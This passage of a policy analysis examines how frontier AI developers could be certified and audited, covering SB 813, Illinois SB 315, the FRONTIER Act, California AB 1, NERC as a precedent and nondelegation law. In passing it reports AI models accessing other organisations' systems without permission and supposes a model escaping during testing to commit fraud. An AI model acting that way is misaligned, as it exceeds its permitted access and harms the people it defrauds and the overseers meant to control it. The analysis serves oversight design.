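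Cloud providers come closest to the browser's position. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell other companies' models to their customers and rent developers the computers used to train them. A provider that withheld computing power from an uncertified developer could stop it from training a dangerous model or using one internally, as well as from selling one.

But the providers would lose far more than a browser maker does. Anthropic alone pays its suppliers billions of dollars a quarter, and the main suppliers have invested in it. They also sell competing models, so a developer they cut off would suspect them of protecting their own products. If they agreed among themselves to refuse a developer, they could face an antitrust case. Google, Meta and xAI have their own data centres, so a boycott would hardly affect them.

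Large buyers can act without such an agreement. A hospital group could refuse to buy uncertified models, and a government could make certification a condition of its contracts, as the Pentagon tried to do with CMMC. If buyers who account for 5 per cent of a developer's $40 billion in annual revenue insist on a certificate, the developer has $2 billion a year at stake. That easily justifies paying for an assessment, but it may not be enough to make the developer hold back its best model for three months while competitors release theirs.

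Buyers also have no power over models that are not for sale. Several of the incidents in 2026 happened during internal testing, and a developer could keep using an uncertified model for its own research while it sold certified ones. A buyer's contract could set terms for internal use, but the buyer would need an assessor inside the company to check whether the developer complied.

### How SB 813 lost its legal protection

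A legislature can make a certificate valuable without making it compulsory by protecting its holders in court. The first version of California's SB 813 took this approach in 2025. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have defeated the lawsuit unless the misconduct was intentional.

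The committee illustrated the problem with the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars. The company notices serious safety faults but sends the cars out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family would not have been able to sue either the company or the developer. The committee also thought that companies would avoid looking for dangers in a certified product, because intent would be harder to prove if they didn't know about the dangers. It expected competing certifiers to lower their standards to attract clients.

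Fathom, which sponsored the bill, thought only a handful of organisations were qualified to become certifiers, including itself. Reviews of a certifier's independence would also have been weak, since each certifier would have audited itself and sent the results to the Attorney General.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification defeats claims for injury and property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
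| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | The court presumes that the developer of a certified product took due care, until it receives evidence to the contrary |
| January 2026 | No protection |
| Law signed in September 2026 | An audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

The presumption of due care would have protected defendants much less than the original defence, because a person who sues for negligence already has to show that the defendant was careless, and evidence of carelessness could also have overcome the presumption. The January version had no presumption. TechNet, a technology industry association, objected that the framework "lacks clear incentives", according to a Senate floor analysis. It had also opposed the version with full protection.

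The final wording, as reproduced by GovBuddy, gives developers little reason to hire an assessor. The Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' association, had pointed out in 2025 that courts can already consider whether a company followed industry standards. If an audit listed a fault that the developer then ignored, the victim's lawyers would want the jury to see it, so a developer worried mainly about lawsuits might prefer to have no audit.

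### Dean Ball's case for a safe harbour

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes the fullest case for offering legal protection in exchange for certification. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote the paper, which states that the views are his own.

In his proposal, a government commission licenses several private bodies, which set safety standards and audit the developers that choose to join. A certified developer can't be sued in tort (the law of wrongful injuries) when someone else misuses its model. It loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also remains liable for its own use of its models, for example if one escapes during a test and defrauds people.

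Ball compares AI to telephones and electricity because he thinks it will have just as many uses. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company that carried the call. Courts often ask whether a company could reasonably have foreseen a harm, but almost any human act involves intelligence, so an AI developer could foresee nearly anything. Ball also expects victims to sue the richest company involved, which may not be the one most at fault. Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up, used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If somebody had caused harm with it, Anthropic would have been the easiest target for a lawsuit.

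Critics also complain that lawsuits are slow, unpredictable and expensive. Ball cites estimates that only about half of the compensation awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with 85 per cent in the American programme for vaccine injuries. He worries that judges and juries who know little about the technology would write the standards, and that one badly reasoned ruling could set back the American AI industry by months.

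One important weakness in the comparison with telephones is that a phone company does not listen to its customers' calls, while a developer that runs its own model can monitor requests and train the model to refuse harmful ones. Ball lists monitoring and resistance to manipulation among the tasks for which only a developer can take primary responsibility. He would answer that a specialist certifier can enforce these duties better than a jury. That may be true of a good certifier, but under his plan a developer with a mediocre certifier would keep its protection until the government noticed the certifier's failings.

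Ball's figures on compensation also count against his plan. The vaccine programme pays victims from a fund, but his safe harbour has none, so a victim could sue only the person who misused the model, who may be anonymous, abroad or penniless.

The protection may also be worth too little to support a strict standard. If a developer expected to lose one $1 billion misuse lawsuit every 50 years, protection would save it $20 million a year on average. The developer would not join if certification cost more than that, unless it also valued the reputation or the certainty. Developers with the most dangerous products would gain the most from joining, much as the least trustworthy websites had the most to gain from a privacy seal.

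Ball suggests a milder alternative, in which certified developers get full protection only below a limit, such as $500 million in property damage. Above it, they would get a presumption of reasonable care or no protection at all. This is a better design because they would still fear lawsuits over the largest disasters. But a developer could go bankrupt long before it had paid for such a disaster, so lawsuits alone would not make it careful enough.

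The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* raises a different concern, that lawmakers could decide too early what the rules should be and who should certify compliance. Ball wants several competing certifiers partly to avoid this. But if courts treated the first certifier's standard as the definition of reasonable care, later certifiers would find it hard to adopt a different one.

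### What states offer companies with good cybersecurity

Several states already give companies some legal protection after a data breach if they followed a recognised security standard.

| State and year | Protection | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | A defence against tort claims that poor security caused the breach | The company's written security programme must reasonably conform to a recognised standard |
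| Utah, 2021 | A similar defence | The company loses it if it knew of a threat and did not respond in reasonable time |
| Connecticut, 2021 | No punitive damages, which punish a company beyond compensating its victims | It does not cover gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Texas, 2025 | No punitive damages | It covers only businesses with fewer than 250 employees |

The recognised standards include ISO/IEC 27001 and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's cybersecurity framework. A certificate doesn't settle the case under any of the four laws, because the company has to show in court that it was actually following the standard. A lenient assessor can't do that for it, so companies have much less reason to shop for one. Such shopping was among the main objections to the first SB 813.

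The Connecticut and Texas approach would suit AI best. Victims could still recover their losses, and developers would still save money by preventing harm. But a developer would not face an extra penalty for harm that occurred despite careful work. A legislature could deny this protection to any developer that hid relevant evidence from its assessor.

There is little case law on these defences, and companies have other reasons to follow security standards, including customer demand, so nobody knows how much the defences change companies' behaviour. The standards also mostly describe good processes. Following them is reasonable evidence that a company took care to protect a customer database, but much weaker evidence of whether a developer's model could help build a weapon.

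### Insurance and AIUC-1

A company that insures AI has a financial reason to want an honest assessment of it, as boiler insurers did in the nineteenth century. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in 2025, is trying to combine inspection with insurance for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

The AIUC-1 standard covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and wider harm to society. An approved auditor examines the company's controls, and testers try to make its AI agent misbehave, for example by leaking one customer's data to another or inventing a refund policy. A certificate lasts a year, with new tests at least every quarter. Companies can use the results to obtain insurance against failures by the agent. Several companies, including ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, have been through this process.

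Quarterly tests suit a product that changes constantly, and an insurer can charge a higher premium when a customer's results fall short of a full pass but don't justify refusing cover. If an airline's chatbot started promising refunds that did not exist, the insurer would see the claims within months and could tighten the tests. An assessor that only sells certificates may never learn about such failures.

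A firm's incentive to keep a certification standard strict depends on whether it bears the losses. A firm that writes the standard, arranges the policies and passes the risk to other insurers earns more when it certifies more customers. Such a firm should keep a substantial share of each loss itself, or the insurers that do bear the risk should control the standard.

Insurance is much less promising for catastrophes. Insurers base prices on past claims, and there are none for an AI-assisted pandemic. Some insurers have moved away from covering AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses excluding harm from generative AI to general business policies. An insurer that did cover a frontier developer would limit its payout and care little about damage beyond that limit. With a limit of $100 million, it would lose the same amount in a $200 million accident as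 in a $200 billion one.

### The White House accord

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also asks its six signatories to accept outside audits without a legal duty. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems
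- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The wording on hacking came after Anthropic reported four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents during testing. Trump compared the accord to a constitution and said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety (The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026)). He also said AI companies should police themselves.

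The accord contained no dates. The companies agreed on dates with the administration's Super Intelligence Force, and the White House published them on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to keep watch on how safe its models are |
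| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for building technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum company standards that the controls must meet |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance |

A company must hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due. The auditor could point out gaps in a draft, but can't yet test whether the company meets the final version. Each company will also write its own standards, which gives it the same reason to make them easy to meet as it has with its frontier AI framework.

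The published promises do not specify who qualifies as an auditor, which models the audit covers, how much access the auditor gets, whether anyone outside the company will see the results, or when the work must be finished. OpenAI and Anthropic could probably meet the 31 December deadline with the assessors they already have, while another company could hire an accounting firm to review its paperwork. Either approach would count as having an external auditor.

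It is also unclear who would act if a company missed a deadline. The Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority (Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). In October it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The administration could still put pressure on a company through government contracts or export controls, which it used against Anthropic's models in June. But it could use the same tools against a company that had kept its promises and fallen out with the president.

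Two existing kinds of law offer a more predictable route. The first is consumer protection law, which the Federal Trade Commission can enforce against companies that deceive the public about what they do. The commission accused TRUSTe, the privacy seal company, of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle in 2014. A developer that announced an independent audit and never had one could face a similar case. If the developer hired an auditor but gave them almost no access, the commission would find it harder to bring a case, because the accord did not promise any particular access.

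California's SB 53 could have more effect, because it requires large developers to follow their own frontier AI frameworks. If a developer's framework committed it to the accord's audit, with a deadline and a minimum level of access, the state's Attorney General could seek a penalty if the developer broke that commitment. The accord doesn't require developers to add the audit to their frameworks, and a developer that wanted to remain free to skip it would leave it out.

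## The powers a statute has to grant

For nearly four decades, American electricity companies followed reliability standards that nobody could enforce. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes those standards, is the closest working precedent for an AI certification body. It is a private non-profit that electricity users fund, and its rules are now binding because a federal agency approves them.

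### How electricity standards became law

The electricity industry founded NERC in 1968, after a blackout across the north-eastern United States. NERC set standards for keeping the grid stable, but companies that ignored them faced no fine.

On 14 August 2003 several power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and switched off. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, the company responsible for them, had failed, so its control room staff did not realise how serious the problem was. The failures spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A joint American and Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy had broken several of NERC's rules, including one that gave it 30 minutes to return the system to a safe state after losing an important line. The task force called for the rules to be made mandatory, and Congress did this in the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

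The act required the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to certify one organisation to write and enforce the standards. FERC chose NERC, and the first binding standards took effect in June 2007. NERC's trustees must be independent of the companies it regulates. FERC approves NERC's budget, and electricity suppliers collect the money from their customers in proportion to the power each uses. A typical household pays less than a dollar a year.

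Industry experts draft each standard and the companies vote on it, but the standard isn't binding until FERC approves it. FERC can't write a standard itself, though it can order NERC to produce one. After gunmen disabled a California substation in 2013, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard for physical security, and NERC met the deadline.

NERC also has cybersecurity standards, and regional organisations audit the most important grid operators against them about every three years. An operator might have to show that it cut off dismissed employees' access to critical systems within 24 hours. The maximum penalty is more than $1 million per violation per day. A company can contest a penalty before NERC, then FERC, then a federal court.

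In 2019 NERC fined one utility $10 million for 127 cybersecurity violations, 13 of which it rated as serious. NERC did not name the utility, but journalists identified it as Duke Energy, which had about $24.5 billion in revenue the previous year. If they were right, the fine equalled less than four hours of revenue.

Critics also object to the secrecy. Since 2020, FERC and NERC have published almost nothing about individual cybersecurity violations, because the details could help attackers. As a result, customers and investors can't tell which utilities are careless.

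The most serious criticism of NERC is that companies vote on standards that will cost them money. In 2011 cold weather shut down many power plants in Texas, and NERC responded with voluntary guidance on preparing plants for winter. Ten years later the cold shut down plants again, millions of homes lost power, and Texas officials counted 246 deaths from the storm. FERC could have ordered NERC to write binding winter standards at any time in the decade before that storm, but it only approved such standards six months afterward.

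NERC is only a partial model for an AI certification body. One utility's mistake can black out its neighbours, so utilities have a reason to want strict rules for each other. NERC also deals mostly with failures that engineers understand, and punishing a utility by turning off the power would make little sense. An AI certification body needs most of NERC's powers, plus a way to keep a dangerous model from being used.

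### Making developers take part and open their doors

Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, set up a voluntary federal review. A developer that expects a bad result can decline, so a voluntary review will tend to miss the models that most need examining. A statute can require every developer above some threshold to undergo assessment.

A threshold based on revenue will miss a company that trains dangerous models for its own research and sells nothing. Spending on research or computing is a better measure. The supervising agency should also be able to lower the threshold, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power.

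A duty to undergo assessment achieves little if the developer decides what the assessor sees. Larkspur, the invented developer, could offer its public chatbot and a folder of policies and say it had cooperated. METR has much better access at Anthropic, but only because Anthropic agreed to it. The law should therefore give assessors a right to examine unreleased models, versions without safeguards and internal records, and to interview staff.

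This right also has to cover suppliers. If half of Larkspur's model weights are in a cloud provider's data centre, the provider could refuse to let the assessor in even if Larkspur wanted to help. The statute could require every provider that stores frontier models to admit assessors, or forbid developers from using providers that refuse.

### Publishing findings and protecting the people behind them

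A certification body has to be able to announce that a developer failed. Without legal protection, Larkspur could ask a court to block the announcement as a breach of confidence, or sue the body for defamation. Even a lawsuit that Larkspur was sure to lose could cost a small non-profit enough to make it hesitate to announce the next failure. The statute should protect findings that the body publishes in good faith, but not findings it knows to be false.

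The body will also hold descriptions of security holes that nobody has fixed yet. Government agencies must release many of their documents to anyone who asks, so the law needs to exempt these descriptions. Such an exemption can grow too wide, as NERC's case shows. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the developer's name, the verdict and the type of failure immediately, and to release technical details after the developer has fixed the problem.

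Some of the best evidence will come from employees. The Larkspur engineer who remembers colleagues rerunning a hacking test until the score fell has to know that Larkspur can't fire anyone for reporting this or sue them for breaking a confidentiality agreement. The same protection should cover contractors and former staff, who may know as much and have less to lose by talking.

### Letting competitors agree on a standard

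Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. If developers agreed through a certification body to hold back every model that scored too high on a hacking test, a customer or a smaller rival could accuse them of forming a cartel. The developers' lawyers might tell them not to join, or even not to discuss the limit.

Government supervision can solve this. In 1975 the Supreme Court let the New York Stock Exchange fix brokers' commissions, which would normally be illegal, because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise them.

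A general antitrust exemption would be a mistake, because companies can also use safety standards to harm their rivals. In 1980, makers of steel tubing for electrical wires recruited about 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against plastic tubing at its annual meeting, where it lost by four votes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that one of the steel companies was not immune from a plastic tubing manufacturer's antitrust suit. An exemption for AI should therefore cover only the rules the supervising agency has approved and the discussions needed to write them. Developers that privately agreed on prices or tried to shut out open-source competitors would still break the law.

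### Penalties and the power to stop a model

A certification body needs several penalties between a small fine and a ban, such as a public warning, a fine that grows each day, and the suspension of a certificate. A body that can only impose a ban will rarely do so, because a ban is far too harsh for a violation like a late report, and a rich developer will treat a small fine as a business expense. The body also needs the power to bar a manager responsible for a violation from approving future models.

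A fine also comes too late if a model has already helped someone build a weapon. To address this, a legislature can either require a certificate before a developer uses or releases a new model, or let developers go ahead unless the government orders them to stop.

These rules differ in what happens while a model's safety is still uncertain. Suppose Larkspur's assessment takes 14 weeks but the model is ready after ten. If the law required a certificate, Larkspur would have to wait another four weeks. If the law relied on stop orders, Larkspur could release the model at ten weeks, and to stop it the government would have to show that the model was dangerous before testing was finished. Requiring a certificate is safer for major new models, where unfinished tests are most likely to miss something. The certification body should have a deadline, after which the supervising agency decides. Otherwise,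 the body could delay a model indefinitely without having to justify a refusal.

### Appeals and a supervisor that can step in

A developer that loses a certificate should be able to appeal to someone who had no part in the decision. The decision should normally stay in force during the appeal, since Larkspur could otherwise keep a dangerous model on sale for a year by contesting every finding. Strict deadlines for deciding appeals would limit the damage from a wrong decision.

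Developers will appeal only when the certification body is too strict. Nobody outside the company has a ready way to contest a certificate that the developer should not have received. The law could let employees, customers and public-interest groups ask the supervising agency to review a certificate, and require the agency to answer in writing.

The agency also needs the power to act when the certification body fails to. FERC can investigate and fine a utility without waiting for NERC, but it cannot write standards itself, so it depends on NERC and the industry to draft them. Thomas's blueprint for an AI regulator avoids this dependence by letting the agency write a rule if the private body's version is inadequate. The law may also need such supervision to survive in court, because the Constitution limits the power Congress can give private organisations.

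### What Illinois requires

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The governor signed it in July 2026. The act made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

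The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the bill's earlier text in May, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an auditor each year from 2028. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts on frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may restrict note-taking and insist that the auditor read sensitive documents on the developer's premises.

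The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency. Those rules set no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so a developer that followed a weak framework could get a clean report.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and should normally explain why. The amendment gives the state a right to see only the redacted report, so an official who suspected that a developer had removed an embarrassing finding would have no clear way to check.

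### What the FRONTIER Act would add

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of a much broader federal law. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* covers worker training and AI research as well as frontier models. Under the draft, licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) would check whether developers obeyed the law and whether their safety measures were adequate. Nobody had formally introduced it by December, according to Newsweek.

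Obernolte turned part of the draft into a separate bill in July (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), began with five cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not become law when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its supporters have to introduce it again.

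The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | An annual audit of whether it follows its framework |
| Very large developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same audit, plus continuous assessment by a licensed IVO |

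A laboratory that spent $20 billion on AI and sold nothing would need neither kind of assessment. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them.

For the very large developers, the bill goes much further than Illinois does. An IVO would have access to staff and systems as well as documents. It would judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, including for models that only employees use. At least every six months, it would send its report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw it.

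The developer would have 14 days to say how it would respond to any recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether the response was good enough. The bill itself does not require the developer to follow the recommendations, but the Commerce Department could write rules on mandatory corrective action and decide how strict to make them.

The definition of adequate safeguards is a bigger problem. A model meets the standard if its expected benefits outweigh the expected harm from a catastrophe. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits but had a 5 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss would be $50 billion, so the model could pass. Most of the people who might die would have had no say in taking that risk. Benefits are also easy to exaggerate before release. A fixed limit on the probability of a catastrophe would be safer, though assessors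 would still struggle to estimate that probability.

IVOs would be largely immune from lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This immunity would encourage qualified organisations to apply, since a single lawsuit could otherwise bankrupt them. But an IVO would also have less to lose by being careless, and the developer would still choose and pay it. The Commerce Department could revoke an IVO's licence or demand a new assessment to reproduce its findings. The department would have to use these powers often to make up for the weaker threat of a lawsuit.

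### How an emergency order would work

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that found such a risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary could also act without a referral.

Suppose the secretary served Larkspur with a provisional order on 1 March. The order would take effect immediately and last at most 45 days, until 15 April. Larkspur could ask for a hearing by 11 March, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days. If the evidence held up, the secretary could issue a final order for 90 days and renew it after making a new finding. Larkspur could challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, but the order would stay in force unless the court decided otherwise. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who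 did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The administration could not use export controls for that purpose, though it could still use them against a different threat, such as foreign espionage. This would give developers some protection from a president who disliked them.

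The word "imminent" leaves a large gap. If an IVO found that Larkspur's security was too weak to protect a dangerous model, but knew of nobody planning to steal it, the secretary might not be able to issue an order, so Larkspur could release the model despite a bad report.

### Testing the laws against the list

| Power | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to undergo assessment | Annual audit from 2028 | Annual audit, plus continuous assessment of very large developers |
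| Access | Materials the auditor reasonably needs | Materials, records, staff and systems |
| Publication | The developer publishes a redacted report | The same, but the government can see the full report and review redactions by very large developers |
| Protection of secrets | Security rules for auditors and an exemption from public records requests | The same |
| Protection of whistleblowers | Yes | None |
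| Antitrust exemption | None | None |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Up to $1 million per violation per day, and $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders |
| Appeal | The developer can defend itself in court | A hearing, then the courts |
| Supervisor | The state enforces the law but does not supervise auditors | The Commerce Department licenses IVOs and can order new assessments |

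California's SB 813 fails in the first row, because it compels no developer to do anything.

The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protection, which is surprising because the Great American AI Act draft has a section on it. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have the right to question Larkspur's staff, but the bill would not stop Larkspur from firing an engineer who answered honestly. Both proposals rely on an assessor's report instead of creating a body that issues certificates, so readers would have to work out whether the developer passed.

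### What a $3 million penalty means to a developer

Latham & Watkins notes that only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce SB 315. The maximum penalty for a repeated violation is $3 million. The table compares this with the penalty for 30 days of violations under the FRONTIER Act.

| Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million annual revenue | Share of $50 billion annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, one repeated violation: $3 million | 0.6 per cent | 0.006 per cent |
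| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting 30 days: $30 million | 6 per cent | 0.06 per cent |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order for 30 days: $300 million | 60 per cent | 0.6 per cent |

A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns the $3 million Illinois penalty in about 32 minutes. If a new model would bring in $10 billion a year, each day of delay costs $27 million in sales, so paying the penalty would be cheaper than delaying the model by three hours.

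Developers also care about their reputations, and a lawsuit by a state attorney general could scare off customers and investors. But the penalty itself would deter only the smallest companies that the law covers. Under its AI Act, the European Union can fine the developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue, which would be $1.5 billion for the larger developer. An American law should also set fines as a percentage of revenue, so that they grow with the company.

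### Audits without approved auditors, and approved auditors without audits

| Law or proposal | Do developers need an assessment? | Does government approve the assessors? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Apparently not |
| California SB 813 | No | Yes, if they apply |
| Great American AI Act draft | Yes | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Only those that assess very large developers |
| California AB 1 | Yes, for large developers | The state assigns them |

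Illinois sets requirements for auditors but appears to have no licence or register for them. Developers will decide whether their auditors are competent, and the state may not learn of a bad choice until something has gone wrong. California will approve auditors, but no one will have to hire them.

Illinois could fix its half of the problem by accepting only auditors that California had designated. But California's agency has until 1 January 2028 to write its criteria, and the Illinois audit duty begins that same day, so the first Illinois audits would probably have to go ahead without designated auditors.

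### California's ASSURE Act

On 7 December 2026 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would give California both halves. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act*, 2026). Larkspur could no longer replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one, as it still could in Illinois or under the FRONTIER Act.

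The bill defines a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, so a company that spends that much would have to follow the strictest rules even if it had no revenue. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, the bill would also lower the computing threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports that the bill would extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models.

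The bill would require developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, and wants the new definition to cover such cases. The bill would also strengthen whistleblower protections and let California's Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training, use or release.

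Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill but expects legislators to fix some technical problems first. The emergency office usually deals with fires and earthquakes, so it would need expert staff to judge when to use its new power to halt training runs worth billions of dollars.

A companion bill, SB 27, would let the same office limit the share of computing power that developers spend on AI research. The office could also delay the use of new models to automate that research. According to Newsweek, developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power, and an independent party would verify the reports. An assessor could check such figures against electricity use and cloud bills.

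### Whether Congress will override the states

Congress can override state laws, which is called preemption. The draft Great American AI Act would preempt for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI-model development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

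The FRONTIER Act would override a narrower set of state laws, but with no end date. States could no longer impose new duties on developers related to transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits or incident reporting. They could still protect children, decide which AI systems their own agencies buy, and enforce general laws that do not target AI developers. State attorneys general could also help enforce the federal law.

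Supporters want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, and they are right that the rules differ. Illinois defines a large developer by its annual revenue, while AB 1 would define it by research spending. A developer might need different auditors, reports and deadlines in each state, and the few qualified assessors would spend time repeating each other's work. Illinois's May amendment partly solves this by letting developers comply by following a federal law that the state has designated, if that law has equivalent rules on incident reporting and audits.

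The case against preemption is that the states have acted while Congress has not. AB 1 would be particularly vulnerable to preemption. The FRONTIER Act would probably block AB 1's state-assigned evaluators and incident reports, but AB 1's emergency orders might survive because the federal bill does not list them among the subjects states may not regulate.

The bill's timing could also leave developers without audits for a while. If Congress passed it on 1 July 2027, the ban on new state duties would apply at once. If a court then decided that the ban covered the Illinois law, the audits due to begin there in January 2028 would not happen, and large developers would have until 1 July 2028 to hire an auditor under the federal law.

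The requirement to use an IVO could take even longer to reach very large developers, because it would begin a year after the Commerce Department licensed the first IVO with room for a client. If the department took 180 days to write the licensing rules and three more months to license an IVO, the requirement would begin in March 2029. If it never licensed one, the requirement would never begin. Congress could prevent this by setting a fixed date for the first assessments and leaving state audit laws in force until then.

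## Constitutional limits on private bodies with public powers

Suppose Congress let a private certification body block dangerous models, and the body blocked Larkspur's. Larkspur could dispute the test results, but its lawyers might prefer to argue that the body had no right to decide. The US Constitution gives governmental power to Congress, the president and the courts. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, they may get help from a private organisation but may not give it governmental power without supervising it.

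### Two coal cases and a telephone fund

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), two Supreme Court cases about coal set the doctrine's basic limits. The first, *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), concerned a law that let the largest coal producers and their miners negotiate minimum wages and maximum hours that also bound smaller producers. A big mine with modern machinery could have agreed to wages that would ruin a competitor. The Court struck the law down, partly because letting private businesses regulate their rivals violated the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking liberty or property without due process of law.

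Congress then passed a new version. Boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission's authority and the commission set the prices.

The Court returned to the subject in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). American telecommunications companies must pay into a fund that helps make phone and internet service affordable. A private non-profit estimates the fund's costs and the companies' revenues, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses those figures to decide what the companies owe. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the non-profit's work. The Court replied that the agency's approval was enough, "regardless of how freely given", because the recommendations could not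 take effect without it.

This ruling is useful for AI certification because the supervising agency will probably have fewer good engineers than the certification body. The agency could lawfully rely on the body's tests without repeating them, but it would still need some engineers who can question the results.

### The horse-racing cases

In 2020 Congress gave a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the job of writing and enforcing national rules on doping and racetrack safety. Its board has four members from the industry and five from outside it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises the Authority.

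At first, the FTC could only check whether the Authority's rules were consistent with the law. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's choice. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled in 2022 that this arrangement was unconstitutional. Congress responded by letting the FTC cancel, add to or modify the rules, as the SEC can do with FINRA's. Two federal appeals courts have since accepted the amended rulemaking system.

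They disagree about enforcement. The Authority can investigate, search premises, issue subpoenas (legal orders to hand over evidence), impose fines and sue. In one case, its investigators searched a veterinarian's trailer and found two buckets of a newly banned substance that he had forgotten to remove. The Authority fined him $5,000 and banned him from practice for 14 months. A person penalized this way can appeal to an administrative law judge and then to the FTC, but the penalty takes effect immediately unless the judge or the FTC suspends it.

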